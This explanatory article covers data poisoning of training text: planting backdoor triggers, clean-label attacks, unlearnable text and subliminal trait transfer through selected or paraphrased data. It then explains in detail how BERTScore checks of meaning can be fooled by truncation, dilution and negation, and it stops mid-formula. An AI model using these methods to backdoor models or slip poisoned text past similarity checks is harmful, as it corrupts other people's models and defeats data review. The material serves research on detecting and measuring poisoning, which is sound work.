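# Data poisoning of text that preserves meaning, and how perturbed training text is measured against clean text

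## Poisoned training text and the claim that it means the same

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the model behaves differently. With text, the change can be crude, such as a page of gibberish added to a collection of web pages, or so slight that the edited passage seems to mean exactly what it did before. Attackers make slight edits to get unwanted behaviour into other people's models, while writers and publishers make them to stop companies from training usefully on their work. Both groups tend to claim that the edited version, called the perturbed text, means the same as the clean text it replaces, and they often support the claim with a similarity score. Judging the claim requires some understanding of what a model learns from text, because it can learn a good deal besides the meaning.

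### How a model learns from text

A large language model (LLM) works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a developer runs the model over a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lowering the loss raises those probabilities. The loss depends on the exact words and their order, not directly on meaning, so a sentence and its paraphrase are two different training examples, even where no human reader would care about the difference.

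Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, which adversaries can easily manipulate (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with answers. Classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam, learn from texts paired with labels. Training raises the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label.

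### Planting a behaviour and lowering performance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies poisoning by its aim. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall performance. Other poisoning leaves performance mostly unchanged but plants a behaviour that appears on a few chosen inputs. Often this behaviour is a backdoor, which is activated by a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or some subtler feature that the attacker can put into an input later. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also includes attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker never changes the inputs after training and the model misbehaves on ordinary ones.

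Planting a backdoor can take very little text. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 250 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were too few, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or its training set. But anyone who read one of these documents would have seen that something was wrong with it, so the attack works only if nobody inspects them.

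Lowering a model's performance suits an owner of text better than an attacker. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers an owner who publishes text for people to read but does not consent to anyone training a model on it. The owner edits the text before release so that models fine-tuned on it do badly at the task. Text edited this way is called unlearnable text. *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2020) notes that an attacker who lowers performance is easily discovered, because the victim only has to test the model on clean data, whereas a model with a backdoor passes that test. An owner can probably accept being discovered, since a company that sees poor results and throws the text away has done what the owner wanted. The owner loses only if the company finds a way to clean the text and train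 on it.

### Why the editor keeps the meaning

An attacker keeps the meaning because somebody may read the text. NIST notes that edits would ideally preserve the meaning of sentences so that the attack goes unnoticed, and that this is harder with text than with images because words are discrete and can't be changed imperceptibly. An owner keeps the meaning because a forum answer or a set of course notes that is no longer correct is useless to its readers, and an altered clinical record could do harm. A publisher also has outside obligations. *UPTON* (Wang, Le and Lee, 2022), which edits users' posts to hide their authors' style, assumes that the platform must still print the true author's name beside each post.

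In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the text but leaves its label or answer correct. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) compares this with the cruder method of flipping labels. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier of film reviews to call any text positive if it contains the meaningless token "cf". To flip labels, the attacker inserts "cf" into negative reviews and marks them positive, which a careful person relabeling the data will catch. A clean-label attacker inserts "cf" only into reviews that really are positive, so relabeling them turns up no errors.

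A clean-label attack needs far more examples than one that flips labels. In Gupta and Krishna's test on film reviews, fewer than 300 label-flipped examples made the trigger work every time, while the plain clean-label attack took close to 3,000. This is probably because the other words in a positive review are already enough to predict the label "positive", so the model relies little on the trigger. To increase that reliance, Gupta and Krishna first changed a word so that an existing classifier mislabelled the review. In the phrase "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy", labelled positive, they replaced "extravagant" with "extreme", and the classifier then labelled it negative. When the other words suggest the wrong label, the trigger "cf" becomes the useful cue, and the attack needed as little as a fifth of the examples. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about a tenth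 of a percentage point of the 95.4% that an unpoisoned model reached.

People who poison text seldom know which model will be trained on it. They therefore train a surrogate model, look for edits that have the wanted effect on it, and count on the effect transferring to the other model. Gupta and Krishna, for example, chose their word changes with RoBERTa and poisoned BERT. NIST describes transfer as the most popular method for an attacker who knows only part of the victim's system, but it is not guaranteed, and a study that trains only the surrogate does not show whether the effect transfers.

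### Embeddings, cosine similarity and perplexity

Most automatic comparisons of clean and perturbed text rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a passage, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Texts that people use in similar ways tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows *u* and *v* agree in direction:

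$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, score 0. BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, applies this comparison to the individual tokens of two texts, while other measures apply it once to each pair of whole passages.

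Perplexity involves no comparison of meanings. It measures how surprising a text is to some language model. For a text *z* of *T* tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token in view of those before it. The expression in brackets is the training loss again, worked out on this one text. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though it had been choosing among twenty equally likely words at each step. Clumsy edits tend to raise perplexity, which is why editors try to keep it down and why defenders look for places where it jumps. A figure means little without the name of the model that produced it.

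### When two texts mean the same

None of these quantities defines sameness of meaning. The usual definition comes from research on paraphrase. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) treats one text as implying another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true, and notes that paraphrase can be seen as implication in both directions. By this definition, an edit preserves meaning if the original and edited texts imply each other.

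Suppose the clean text is "The clinic did not raise its fees in March", and the clinic really opened in 1998.

| Edit | Perturbed text | Clean implies perturbed | Perturbed implies clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | The clinic did not increase its fees in March. | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped "not" | The clinic did raise its fees in March. | No | No |
| Added clause | The clinic, which opened in 1998, did not raise its fees in March. | No | Yes |

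The swap preserves the meaning. Dropping "not" removes only one short word but reverses what the sentence says. The added clause also changes the meaning, because a reader of the clean text could not learn from it when the clinic opened. People are most inclined to accept this change, since the new sentence is true and keeps everything in the old one. Rejecting it is sensible for training data, because a model can learn the date as readily as anything else in the sentence. When an edit deletes information instead, the original implies the edited version but not the reverse. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give the example of a news sentence about a nun who will attend a hearing on Friday, which an editor shortens to say only that she will attend.

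The definition is imprecise, as Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge. They write that texts with meanings φ₁ and φ₂ are paraphrases if φ₁ together with *B* entails φ₂, and φ₂ together with *B* entails φ₁, where *B* is the knowledge that all readers share. If everybody in town knows when the clinic opened, the date belongs to *B* and the added clause passes after all, but it is sometimes unclear what *B* should contain. Ambiguous words also make the test harder to apply. "A bomb exploded near the French bank" implies an explosion near a building only if the bank is not a riverbank, so it is sensible to settle the meaning from the surrounding text before judging. The test also extends to questions, which matters because so much fine-tuning data consists of prompts. Two questions mean the same if they have the same answers.

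Ordinary readers judge sameness of meaning more loosely than the definition does. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in a chapter of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, had crowdworkers judge 520 pairs of sentences, with ten people judging each pair. One task asked whether the sentences had approximately the same meaning, and separate tasks asked whether each sentence made the other true. Of the pairs with implication in both directions, 94% also counted as paraphrases, but only 64% of the paraphrases had implication in both directions, while 28% had it in one and 8% in neither. In one pair that counted as a paraphrase, girls everywhere had a higher chance of a good education in one sentence and got a good education in the other. So when a study reports that human readers found the perturbed text to mean the same, perhaps a third of those judgments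 would fail the two-way test, though this figure comes from a study with loose instructions and sentences on only three topics.

The same crowdworkers rated similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. Pairs with two-way implication averaged 3.89 and pairs with one-way implication averaged 3.21. That gap is smaller than the typical spread among people rating a single pair, which was 1.05. Similarity ratings, even from people, are therefore a poor way to tell whether an edit adds or drops a fact.

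### Labels, sentences, documents and whole corpora

Keeping the label correct is a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. Chan and colleagues built a generator that works a theme into an existing review while keeping its sentiment the same. Given "He was clever, funny and very engaging", it returned "This place is good Asian food". Both sentences are positive, so the label stays correct, but they have nothing else in common. The attack later changes the label, so it is not clean-label poisoning. Because every review gets one of only two labels, a shared label is almost no evidence of shared content. It is even weaker evidence when the label is an author's name, as in Wang and colleagues' setting, because the name stays correct whatever the platform does to the post. Even the swap of "extravagant" for "extreme" may fail the two-way test, since extreme confidence need not be extravagant,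 though extravagant confidence is presumably extreme.

Whether two texts count as meaning the same can also depend on how much text is compared. Suppose the clean document mentions in its opening paragraph that the clinic opened in 1998. The added clause then changes the meaning of its sentence but not of the document, which already implied it. An edit can also preserve the meaning of a sentence while changing that of the document. "The clinic did not raise its charges in March" looks like a faithful version of the sentence about fees, unless the document elsewhere uses "fees" for what patients pay and "charges" for what insurers pay. A study that compares texts sentence by sentence will miss this second kind of error and report some false ones of the first kind.

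Comparing texts can fail completely when an attacker poisons a corpus by choosing which examples to keep. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) study signals that are present in a dataset but not visible in any single example. Their selection method starts with ordinary prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The attacker gives a model an instruction that describes some trait and measures how much the instruction raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The attacker then keeps the highest-scoring examples unedited and discards the rest. Every remaining example is identical to its clean version, so it passes any test of whether its meaning has changed. Yet *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on such a selection showed the trait more than models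 trained on a random selection from the same data.

The effect of poisoned examples can depend as much on the data around them as on their content. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on the poisoned examples learned little or nothing of the intended trait, and the trait grew stronger as the researchers added clean data around the same examples. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result of Betley and colleagues, who used 90 poisoned examples to give a model a persona. A model trained on those examples alone showed the persona with or without the trigger, but one trained on them with 3,000 harmless examples showed it only with the trigger. The poisoned text was the same in both cases, so any assessment of that text alone would also have been the same.

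### Meaning, notice and effect

Evaluating an edit therefore involves three separate questions: whether the perturbed text means the same as the clean text, whether a reader or a filter would notice the edit, and whether a model trained on the perturbed text differs from one trained on the clean text. Researchers often conflate these. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers call an attack stealthy because its text is hard to detect, while others mean that it poisons only a small share of the data, that the labels are correct, or that the trained model still performs well. Their review treats these as distinct measurements and separates the stealth of the text from the stealth of the model.

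An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still be easy to notice. Inserting the token "cf" into a review, for example, adds no claim, so the original and edited versions still imply each other. But a reader sees at once that the token is nonsense in the middle of a sentence.

Training text can change a model's behaviour in ways that people struggle to predict from reading it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training examples but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. It scores separately how natural each dataset looks, how hard its effect is to predict, and whether the model's behaviour changes. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets and tried to pick out a behaviour each would cause, they were right in 63% of trials,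 compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials on the same sample, so the text held clues that people mostly could not use.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase a thousand sentences that had nothing to do with animals. Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less or contained words connected with the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it for its favourite animal in fifty different ways. It named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction, and no trigger was involved. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and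 two to three for elephants and wolves, while the difference for owls could have been chance. When the sentences to paraphrase were insults to dolphins, the model still named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

In the experiment with insults, the copy trained on paraphrases from the uninstructed model chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, against 31.8% for a model with no fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance. The other set of paraphrases restated the same sentences and passed the same fidelity check, yet training on it changed the model's choices substantially. Gisler and colleagues had no human readers check the paraphrases, and they used one model as both teacher and student, so small differences in meaning may have slipped through. When a second model rescored a sample of the accepted paraphrases, it rejected about 2% of them.

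## Computing and reading a BERTScore

BERTScore helps answer only one of the three questions about an edit, namely whether the perturbed text means the same as the clean text. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure in the paper *BERTScore* to grade machine translations and image captions against sentences written by people. They call the human sentence the reference and the machine's sentence the candidate. When BERTScore is used to check an edit, the clean text is the reference and the perturbed text is the candidate.

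Older measures such as BLEU count the words and short phrases that two texts share, so they penalise every synonym. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second is a paraphrase. BERTScore compares embeddings, so "imported" can raise the score because its embedding is close to that of "foreign".

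### From two texts to a score

The software first splits both texts into tokens. An encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once, then produces an embedding for every token. These embeddings are contextual, so "bank" gets different embeddings in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Each layer of the encoder computes new embeddings from those of the previous layer, and the user has to choose which layer's embeddings to use. Zhang and colleagues compared the layers of several encoders by how well their scores agreed with human ratings of translations. Scores from intermediate layers agreed best, and agreement dropped sharply in the final layers. Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 9 of the 12 in bert-base-uncased, a small version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and layer 17 of the 24 in RoBERTa-large, the usual choice for English.

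Next, the software discards the special markers that the tokenizer puts at the start and end of each text, and takes the cosine similarity of every clean token with every perturbed token. The result is a matrix. Suppose the clean text is "she was very charming" and the perturbed text is "she was really charming". With invented values, the matrix might look like this:

| Clean ↓ / Perturbed → | she | was | really | charming |
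|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| was | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| very | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| charming | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The three unchanged words score a little under 1 because their context has changed. Each token now takes its closest partner in the other text. Recall averages the best matches of the clean tokens, and precision averages the best matches of the perturbed tokens. If the clean text has *n* tokens with embeddings $\mathbf{x}_i$, the perturbed text has *m* tokens with embeddings $\mathbf{y}_j$, and every embedding has length 1 (so that the product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity), then

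$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall and lies nearer the lower of the two. The largest values in the matrix's rows are 0.98, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.97, so recall is 3.85/4, or 0.9625. The largest values in the columns happen to be the same four numbers, so precision and F1 are also 0.9625.

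Now suppose the editor deletes "very" instead of replacing it. The column for "really" disappears, and for simplicity the other values stay the same. Because the matching is greedy, a token can match one that is already matched, so "very" now pairs with "charming" at 0.86. Recall falls to 0.945, precision rises to 0.973, and F1 comes to 0.959, which is less than 0.004 below the F1 for the synonym swap.

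The deletion lowers recall more than F1, and an added phrase would mostly lower precision. The two numbers therefore correspond loosely to the two directions of implication, so both are worth reporting. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in a set of shortened texts, where recall had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of how well the meaning survived, against 0.36 for precision. Precision correlated better than recall with ratings of grammar. The differences were larger for image captions, where the correlation with one human measure of caption quality was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and slightly negative for precision. Zhang and colleagues still recommend F1 for translation, where it was the most reliable of the three.

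The choice of encoder seems to matter more than the method of matching tokens. Other researchers have replaced greedy matching with methods that pair up the tokens of two texts jointly. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, compared BERTScore with two such alternatives and found that all three performed about equally well with the same encoder. Greedy matching also ignores token position, so word order can affect the score only by changing the embeddings. The word-order test PAWS probes this weakness.

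### Giving rare words more weight

In the plain formula, every token counts equally, so a poor match for "the" costs as much as a poor match for the name of a drug. BERTScore has an optional correction called inverse document frequency, or idf. If *M* is the number of clean texts in the set and *c(w)* is the number that contain the token *w*, the weight of *w* is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{c(w)}{M}$$

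Recall then becomes a weighted average, in which each clean token's best match counts in proportion to its weight:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)}$$

If 400 of 1,000 clean sentences contain "was", 200 contain "she", 100 contain "very" and only 2 contain "charming", the weights are 0.92, 1.61, 2.30 and 6.21, so "charming" makes up more than half of the total. Replacing "very" with "really" gives a weighted recall of 0.963, almost the same as the unweighted 0.9625. If the editor had instead kept "very" and replaced "charming", with matches of 0.97 for "very" and 0.93 for "charming", unweighted recall would still be 0.9625, but weighted recall would fall to 0.949.

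The weights come from the clean texts alone, and the software adds one to the counts to avoid infinite weights. *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, from the newer implementation modern-bert-score, uses log((*M* + 1)/(*c* + 1)), where *M* is the number of clean texts and *c* is the number that contain the token. A word the editor inserts that appears in no clean text has *c* = 0 and gets the highest possible weight, so such insertions strongly affect precision. With a single clean text, every token in it gets a weight of log(2/2) = 0, and weighted recall becomes zero divided by zero. The original software's *BERTScore* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, warns that the weights become inaccurate or invalid when the set is small.

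Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped with captions but brought only a small, inconsistent benefit in translation, and the package leaves it off by default. Weighting probably makes sense for a large collection in which the edits fall on names and technical terms.

### Baseline rescaling

Raw BERTScores occupy only a small part of the range that cosine similarity allows. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by three of the measure's inventors, notes that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Even unrelated sentences can score highly. In *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a thread on the AI company Hugging Face's forum, a user compared "who are you" with "look at the dogs" and got a precision of 0.861, a recall of 0.890 and an F1 of 0.875.

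Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that unrelated text scores high partly because RoBERTa's token embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. The matching then takes the maximum of several such values, which raises the average further. An F1 of 0.875 is an average of best cosine similarities, on a scale where unrelated text already scores above 0.8. It doesn't mean that the sentences share 87.5% of their meaning, or that 87.5% of the words are right.

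Baseline rescaling moves that starting point to zero. Zhang and colleagues took sentences at random from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, paired them up and averaged the BERTScores of the pairs. Their paper mentions a million pairs, and the later post mentions a million sentences that formed half a million pairs. Because the pairs have almost nothing in common, their average *b* shows what the encoder gives to unrelated text. The rescaled score is

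$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

A pair at the baseline *b* gets 0, identical texts get 1, and a pair below the baseline gets a negative score. Precision and recall have separate baselines, and *b* also depends on the encoder, the layer and the language.

Any raw score and its rescaled counterpart determine the baseline *b*, because the formula implies that 1 − *b* = (1 − *F*)/(1 − *F̂*). In the example on PyPI, a raw F1 of 0.9593 becomes 0.7590, so 1 − *b* is 0.0407/0.2410, or about 0.169, and *b* is about 0.831. Rescaling with this baseline multiplies the distance from a perfect score by almost six. A raw 0.90 becomes 0.41, and the synonym swap in the matrix, at 0.9625, becomes 0.78.

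Other encoders have very different baselines. Zhang and colleagues give raw and rescaled scores for several translation systems, from which the baselines in this table follow:

| Encoder and language | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied *b* | A raw 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, English | 0.9433 | 0.6642 | 0.831 | 0.41 |
| Multilingual BERT, French | 0.8899 | 0.7061 | 0.625 | 0.73 |
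| Multilingual BERT, German | 0.8674 | 0.6558 | 0.615 | 0.74 |

The English translations have higher raw scores than the French ones but lower rescaled scores. Neither comparison is reliable, because the languages and test sentences differ too, but the reversal shows how much a raw score can depend on the encoder. An edit reported to keep a BERTScore of 0.90 could be a fairly heavy rewrite if scored with RoBERTa-large and a much lighter one if scored with multilingual BERT.

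Rescaling applies the same linear formula to every pair, so it doesn't change their ranking. It adds no information about meaning, and a rescaled score of 0.76 is still not a percentage. The zero point is only an average, so unrelated sentences can score well above it. "Who are you" and "look at the dogs", for example, score about 0.26 after rescaling. Short, commonplace sentences seem especially prone to this. *Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville Reading and Writing* (2026), which uses BERTScore to look for traces of Melville's reading in his books, reports high precision for very short, generic sentences even where no meaningful similarity exists.

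*Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* reports that rescaling lowers the average score for a standard set of German-to-English machine translations from 0.93 to 0.58. Those systems wrote whole sentences independently of the human reference. An editor who changes two or three words in a paragraph starts from the clean text and should score far higher, so 0.58 is too low a standard for a light edit.

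### Settings that change the score

Two BERTScores are comparable only if they use the same encoder, layer, weighting and rescaling, and published work varies in most of these. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) takes its embeddings from layer 40 of DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses a smaller DeBERTa model and reports only recall. Its printed formula sums the best matches without dividing by the number of tokens, so applying it as written would give longer posts higher scores.

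Software defaults differ as well. The original package uses RoBERTa-large for English but recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli for the closest agreement with human ratings. The `gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore` module in gec-metrics, a tool for scoring grammar corrections, defaults to bert-base-uncased. Hugging Face's version of BERTScore leaves rescaling off by default. Two people who both run BERTScore with default settings may therefore get different scores for the same text.

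According to the PyPI page, a faster tokenizer gives different scores, and a new version of the underlying software library can also change them. RoBERTa's tokenizer creates extra tokens where several spaces occur together, so an editing tool that leaves double spaces can change the score even if the words stay the same.

The package records these settings in a line called a hash code, such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.12(hug_trans=5.0.0)". This one gives the encoder, the layer, that idf weighting was off, and the versions of two pieces of software. The package adds "-rescaled" if the scores are rescaled. The line is useful even for reading the *BERTScore* paper, whose appendix attributes the English scores in the table above to an uncased BERT-base model, while the hash code in the footnote names RoBERTa-large. The implied baseline of 0.831 matches the one from PyPI's example,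 so the hash code is almost certainly right.

Chen and colleagues found BERTScore easier to reproduce than its rivals, and they credit the hash code. When they reran the original evaluation, the correlations with human ratings came within about 0.003 of the published values. For MoverScore, a rival measure, two correlations were 0.012 and 0.031 below the published values. Its developers explained privately that they had prepared those texts differently, which readers could not have learned from the paper or the released code.

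### Dilution and truncation in long texts

Because BERTScore is an average over tokens, the same edit costs less in a longer text. If *k* of a text's *n* tokens match at a low value *s* and the rest match at a high value *t*, the average is

$$t-\frac{k}{n}(t-s)$$

so the loss depends on the share of tokens that match badly, however much those tokens matter. The following invented cases use 0.60 for a bad match and 0.99 for the others, and assume that precision and recall are equal. The rescaled values use the RoBERTa-large baseline.

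| Tokens in the text | Bad matches | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

One badly matched word lowers the score of a four-word sentence sharply, but the effect is diluted in longer texts. In a paragraph of 60 tokens, one bad match leaves a raw score of 0.98 and eight leave 0.94, which most readers would consider near-perfect. Rescaling makes the difference easier to see but doesn't remove the dilution, as the last two rows show. If every token matched at 0.99, the rescaled score would be 0.94, and a single bad match among 500 tokens wouldn't change that score to two decimal places.

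Each token also has more possible matches in a longer text. If an editor changes "fees" to "charges" in one sentence of a long document, the clean "fees" can find a close match in another sentence where the word survives, and the bad match may never enter the average. The BERTScores that Wang and colleagues report for the posts that UPTON edited therefore depend partly on the length of those posts. Scoring sentence by sentence reduces both effects but loses the wider context.

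BERTScore software ignores any text past a maximum length. BERT, RoBERTa and many similar encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and the start and end markers take up two of them. PyPI's page describes BERTScore as undefined for anything beyond the remaining 510, and the package cuts the rest off. Other implementations also trim long input, including TorchMetrics, according to its *bert score* documentation. If an editor rewrites only what follows the first 510 tokens of a document, the original and edited texts get a perfect score. An insertion near the beginning of a long document causes a different error, because it pushes the last few tokens of the perturbed text past the limit. The clean tokens at the end then lose their counterparts, although nobody edited them.

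How much text falls outside the window depends on the collection. *ItColBERT* (2026), which covers an Italian search system rather than BERTScore, reports on a collection of long documents with a median length of 2,666 tokens. With a 512-token window, the system truncated every document, and the encoder read only 20.2% of the collection's tokens. A BERTScore computed with the same window on edited versions of those documents would ignore roughly four fifths of the text.

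An encoder with a longer window avoids the truncation but makes the dilution worse. PyPI's page suggests XLNet, and modern-bert-score uses ModernBERT by default, which accepts 8,192 tokens. Another option is to divide both texts into matching passages and score each pair separately, preferably splitting at paragraph breaks so that an insertion doesn't shift all the later boundaries. *ItColBERT* also divides its documents into overlapping chunks, and it keeps the best chunk's score because a search engine needs to find only one relevant passage, but the worst score is the one to keep when checking an edit.

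### Averages over a corpus

Studies usually average the scores of thousands of pairs, which hides bad pairs much as a long text hides bad matches. Suppose an editor perturbs 1,000 passages, of which 990 score 0.97 and ten score 0.85. The average is 0.969. After rescaling with the RoBERTa-large baseline, it is 0.82 with or without the ten bad pairs. But those ten pairs each score only 0.11 after rescaling, lower than the score for "who are you" against "look at the dogs". Including 9,000 passages that the editor never touched, each with a score of 1, raises the rescaled average to 0.98.

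In poisoned data, the few worst passages can be the ones that matter. The 250 documents Souly and colleagues planted would barely change the average BERTScore of a whole training set, even though each ends in gibberish. The average should at least leave out the passages nobody edited.

Averaging scores makes more sense in BERTScore's original use. Deciding which of two translation systems is better requires an overall grade, and BERTScore is very good at providing one. In the main evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, the F1 averages of whole systems had a correlation of about 0.99 with human judgments for translations into English from six of the seven languages tested. Agreement was much looser on single pairs of sentences, where Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.26 to 0.55. The two statistics are not directly comparable,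 but the gap is large enough to matter. An edited passage is a single pair, so the correlations for whole systems are a poor guide to how far its score can be trusted.

A low score is therefore mainly a reason to read the passage. Sorting the pairs by score takes almost no extra work because the Python tools return precision, recall and F1 for each pair, although the command-line version of the original package prints only the averages. Computing time is rarely an obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 sentence pairs a second on a graphics card that was modest even then, a rate at which 10,000 pairs take less than a minute.

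### What to report

A report of BERTScores for perturbed text should give the full hash code and the details it leaves out, such as whether the figure is precision, recall or F1, how long the texts were, whether the software cut any of them off, and whether anyone changed the spacing or capital letters before scoring. It should give rescaled scores together with the baseline so that readers can recover the raw scores. It should describe the distribution of scores over the edited pairs, for instance by the median, fifth percentile and minimum, rather than give only an average. It should also print the lowest-scoring pairs in full.

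For the invented set of 1,000 passages, the entry might list RoBERTa-large, layer 17, no weighting, and a baseline of 0.831. It would report a median rescaled F1 of 0.82 and a minimum of 0.11, and show the ten passages with the lowest score beside their clean versions. A reader could then tell within a few minutes whether those ten were clumsy paraphrases or had become different texts.

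## Changes of meaning the score misses, and what to check besides

BERTScore nearly always falls when an edit changes a sentence's meaning, but it often falls further when an edit changes only the wording. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an edit is a careful paraphrase or reverses the meaning.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the score falls for different kinds of damage. The study introduced one error at a time into about a thousand machine translations into English, then scored the damaged and undamaged versions against a human translation. BERTScore gave the damaged version the lower score in 98% of cases. The study also expressed each fall as a share of the fall that an empty translation would cause. On this scale, putting the whole sentence into lower case lowered the score by 0.33, changing "he" to "she" by 0.067, and changing a number, such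 as the year a consulate opened from 1979 to 1997, by 0.044. Sorting edited passages from lowest score to highest will therefore put those that lost their capital letters well ahead of those with wrong dates.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested a comparison closer to the one a reviewer of edits faces. Each faulty machine translation was paired with a corrected copy and a separate human translation. With the corrected copy as the reference, the test was whether BERTScore ranked the human translation, which was worded differently, above the faulty one, which shared most of the reference's words. For six of seven error types it did so in only 44% to 50% of cases, no better than chance. The exception was words left in the original language, at 73%. When the human translation was the reference, neither the corrected copy nor the faulty translation had an advantage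 in shared words, and accuracy was at least 97% for every error type. Some types had only about fifteen examples, but the pattern held for all of them. Perturbed text usually starts as a copy of the clean text, so it has the same advantage in shared words as the faulty translation had in the first test.

### Negation, antonyms and obligations

Antonyms fool embeddings because they turn up in similar contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example in which "anger" replaces "happiness" and the BERTScore is 0.85. (Without the name of the encoder that figure is hard to read, since RoBERTa-large gives almost as much to unrelated sentences.)

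The weakness with negation begins in the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which BERT had to fill in the category a thing belongs to, and gave the same answer after researchers added "not" to the sentence. The paper also reviews tests of BERTScore and other measures in which negated sentences kept relatively high scores while other kinds of damage lowered them. *REBEAL* (2026) damages human reference translations in controlled ways. In its tests, minor noise lowered BERTScore by 0.094 on average, while reversed polarity lowered it by only 0.011.

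The most direct evidence comes from law, where one verb can decide whether somebody has a duty. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Some turn *doit* (must) into *peut* (may) or the reverse, while others drop a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or exchange the insurer and the insured. The edited sentences keep about 93% of their words. For each measure *m*, Baral compared the score that a sentence *s* gets against itself, against its edited version *s′* and against an unrelated sentence *u* from the same statutes:

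$$\text{margin}=\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

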